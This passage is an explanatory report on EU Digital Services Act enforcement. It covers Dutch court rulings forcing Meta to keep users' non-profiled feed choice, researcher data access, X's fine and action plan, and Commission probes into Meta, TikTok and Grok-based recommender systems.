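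Meta offered a chronological feed but did not display it prominently, and whenever the user closed the app, it returned to the profiled feed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took the company to court. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that a choice that doesn't last defeats the purpose of the law, which is to give users "genuine autonomy, freedom of choice, and control", as quoted in Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. The court thought having to choose repeatedly would wear people down. The chronological feed also lacked some functions, so people had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. The court did not rule on whether this was deceptive, according to DLA Piper (2025).

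Dutch users have been able to keep their choice since 1 January 2026. Meta appealed, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled against it in March, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). Meta made the change only in the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a statement by groups that had complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. The regulator opened two formal investigations on 5 May 2026. It can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover, and its decision could apply across the EU.

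The field experiments give little reason to expect that this right will reduce polarization. On Facebook, Instagram and X, turning off ranking did not detectably change how people felt about the political parties. The court's argument that people should control their own feeds is a better reason for the right. A lasting setting also helps research. In experiments like the one on X in 2023, participants have to keep their assigned feed, which is hard if the setting resets every time they close the app.

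### Data for researchers and the risks of ranking

The DSA also gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Since 2023, very large platforms have had to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data. In July 2025, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* announced the European Commission's detailed rules for giving vetted researchers internal data as well. Internal data could show what a ranker promoted to whom, which researchers need to audit exposure. But access to data doesn't let outsiders assign users to different rankers.

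Enforcement has been slow. The first decision that a company had broken the DSA came in December 2025, when X was fined, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that X had agreed to screen researchers' applications faster, provide the data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, judged the plan insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted it anyway, with some clarifications, and gave X six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes. An independent audit will follow.

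The Commission has also begun to examine rankers directly. In July 2026 it preliminarily found Meta in breach over addictive design, including highly personalized recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In November it preliminarily found TikTok in breach, objecting that the more people interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The TikTok finding comes close to a legal judgement on a ranker's objective, although it is not final and concerns mental health rather than politics.

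The European Commission's investigation of X's recommendations, opened in 2023, is the case closest to AI systems that select what people see. In January 2026 the Commission extended it, and SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that it now covers X's switch to a ranker based on Grok. The Commission also opened a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot on X after users had it produce sexualized images of real people, including children.

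The Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) pointed out a gap in how the law works. None of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out services they have built in. The same question could arise over Muse, which Meta has begun to offer inside Instagram. If a company doesn't run a very large platform, its agent would be entirely exempt from the duty to offer an alternative without profiling.
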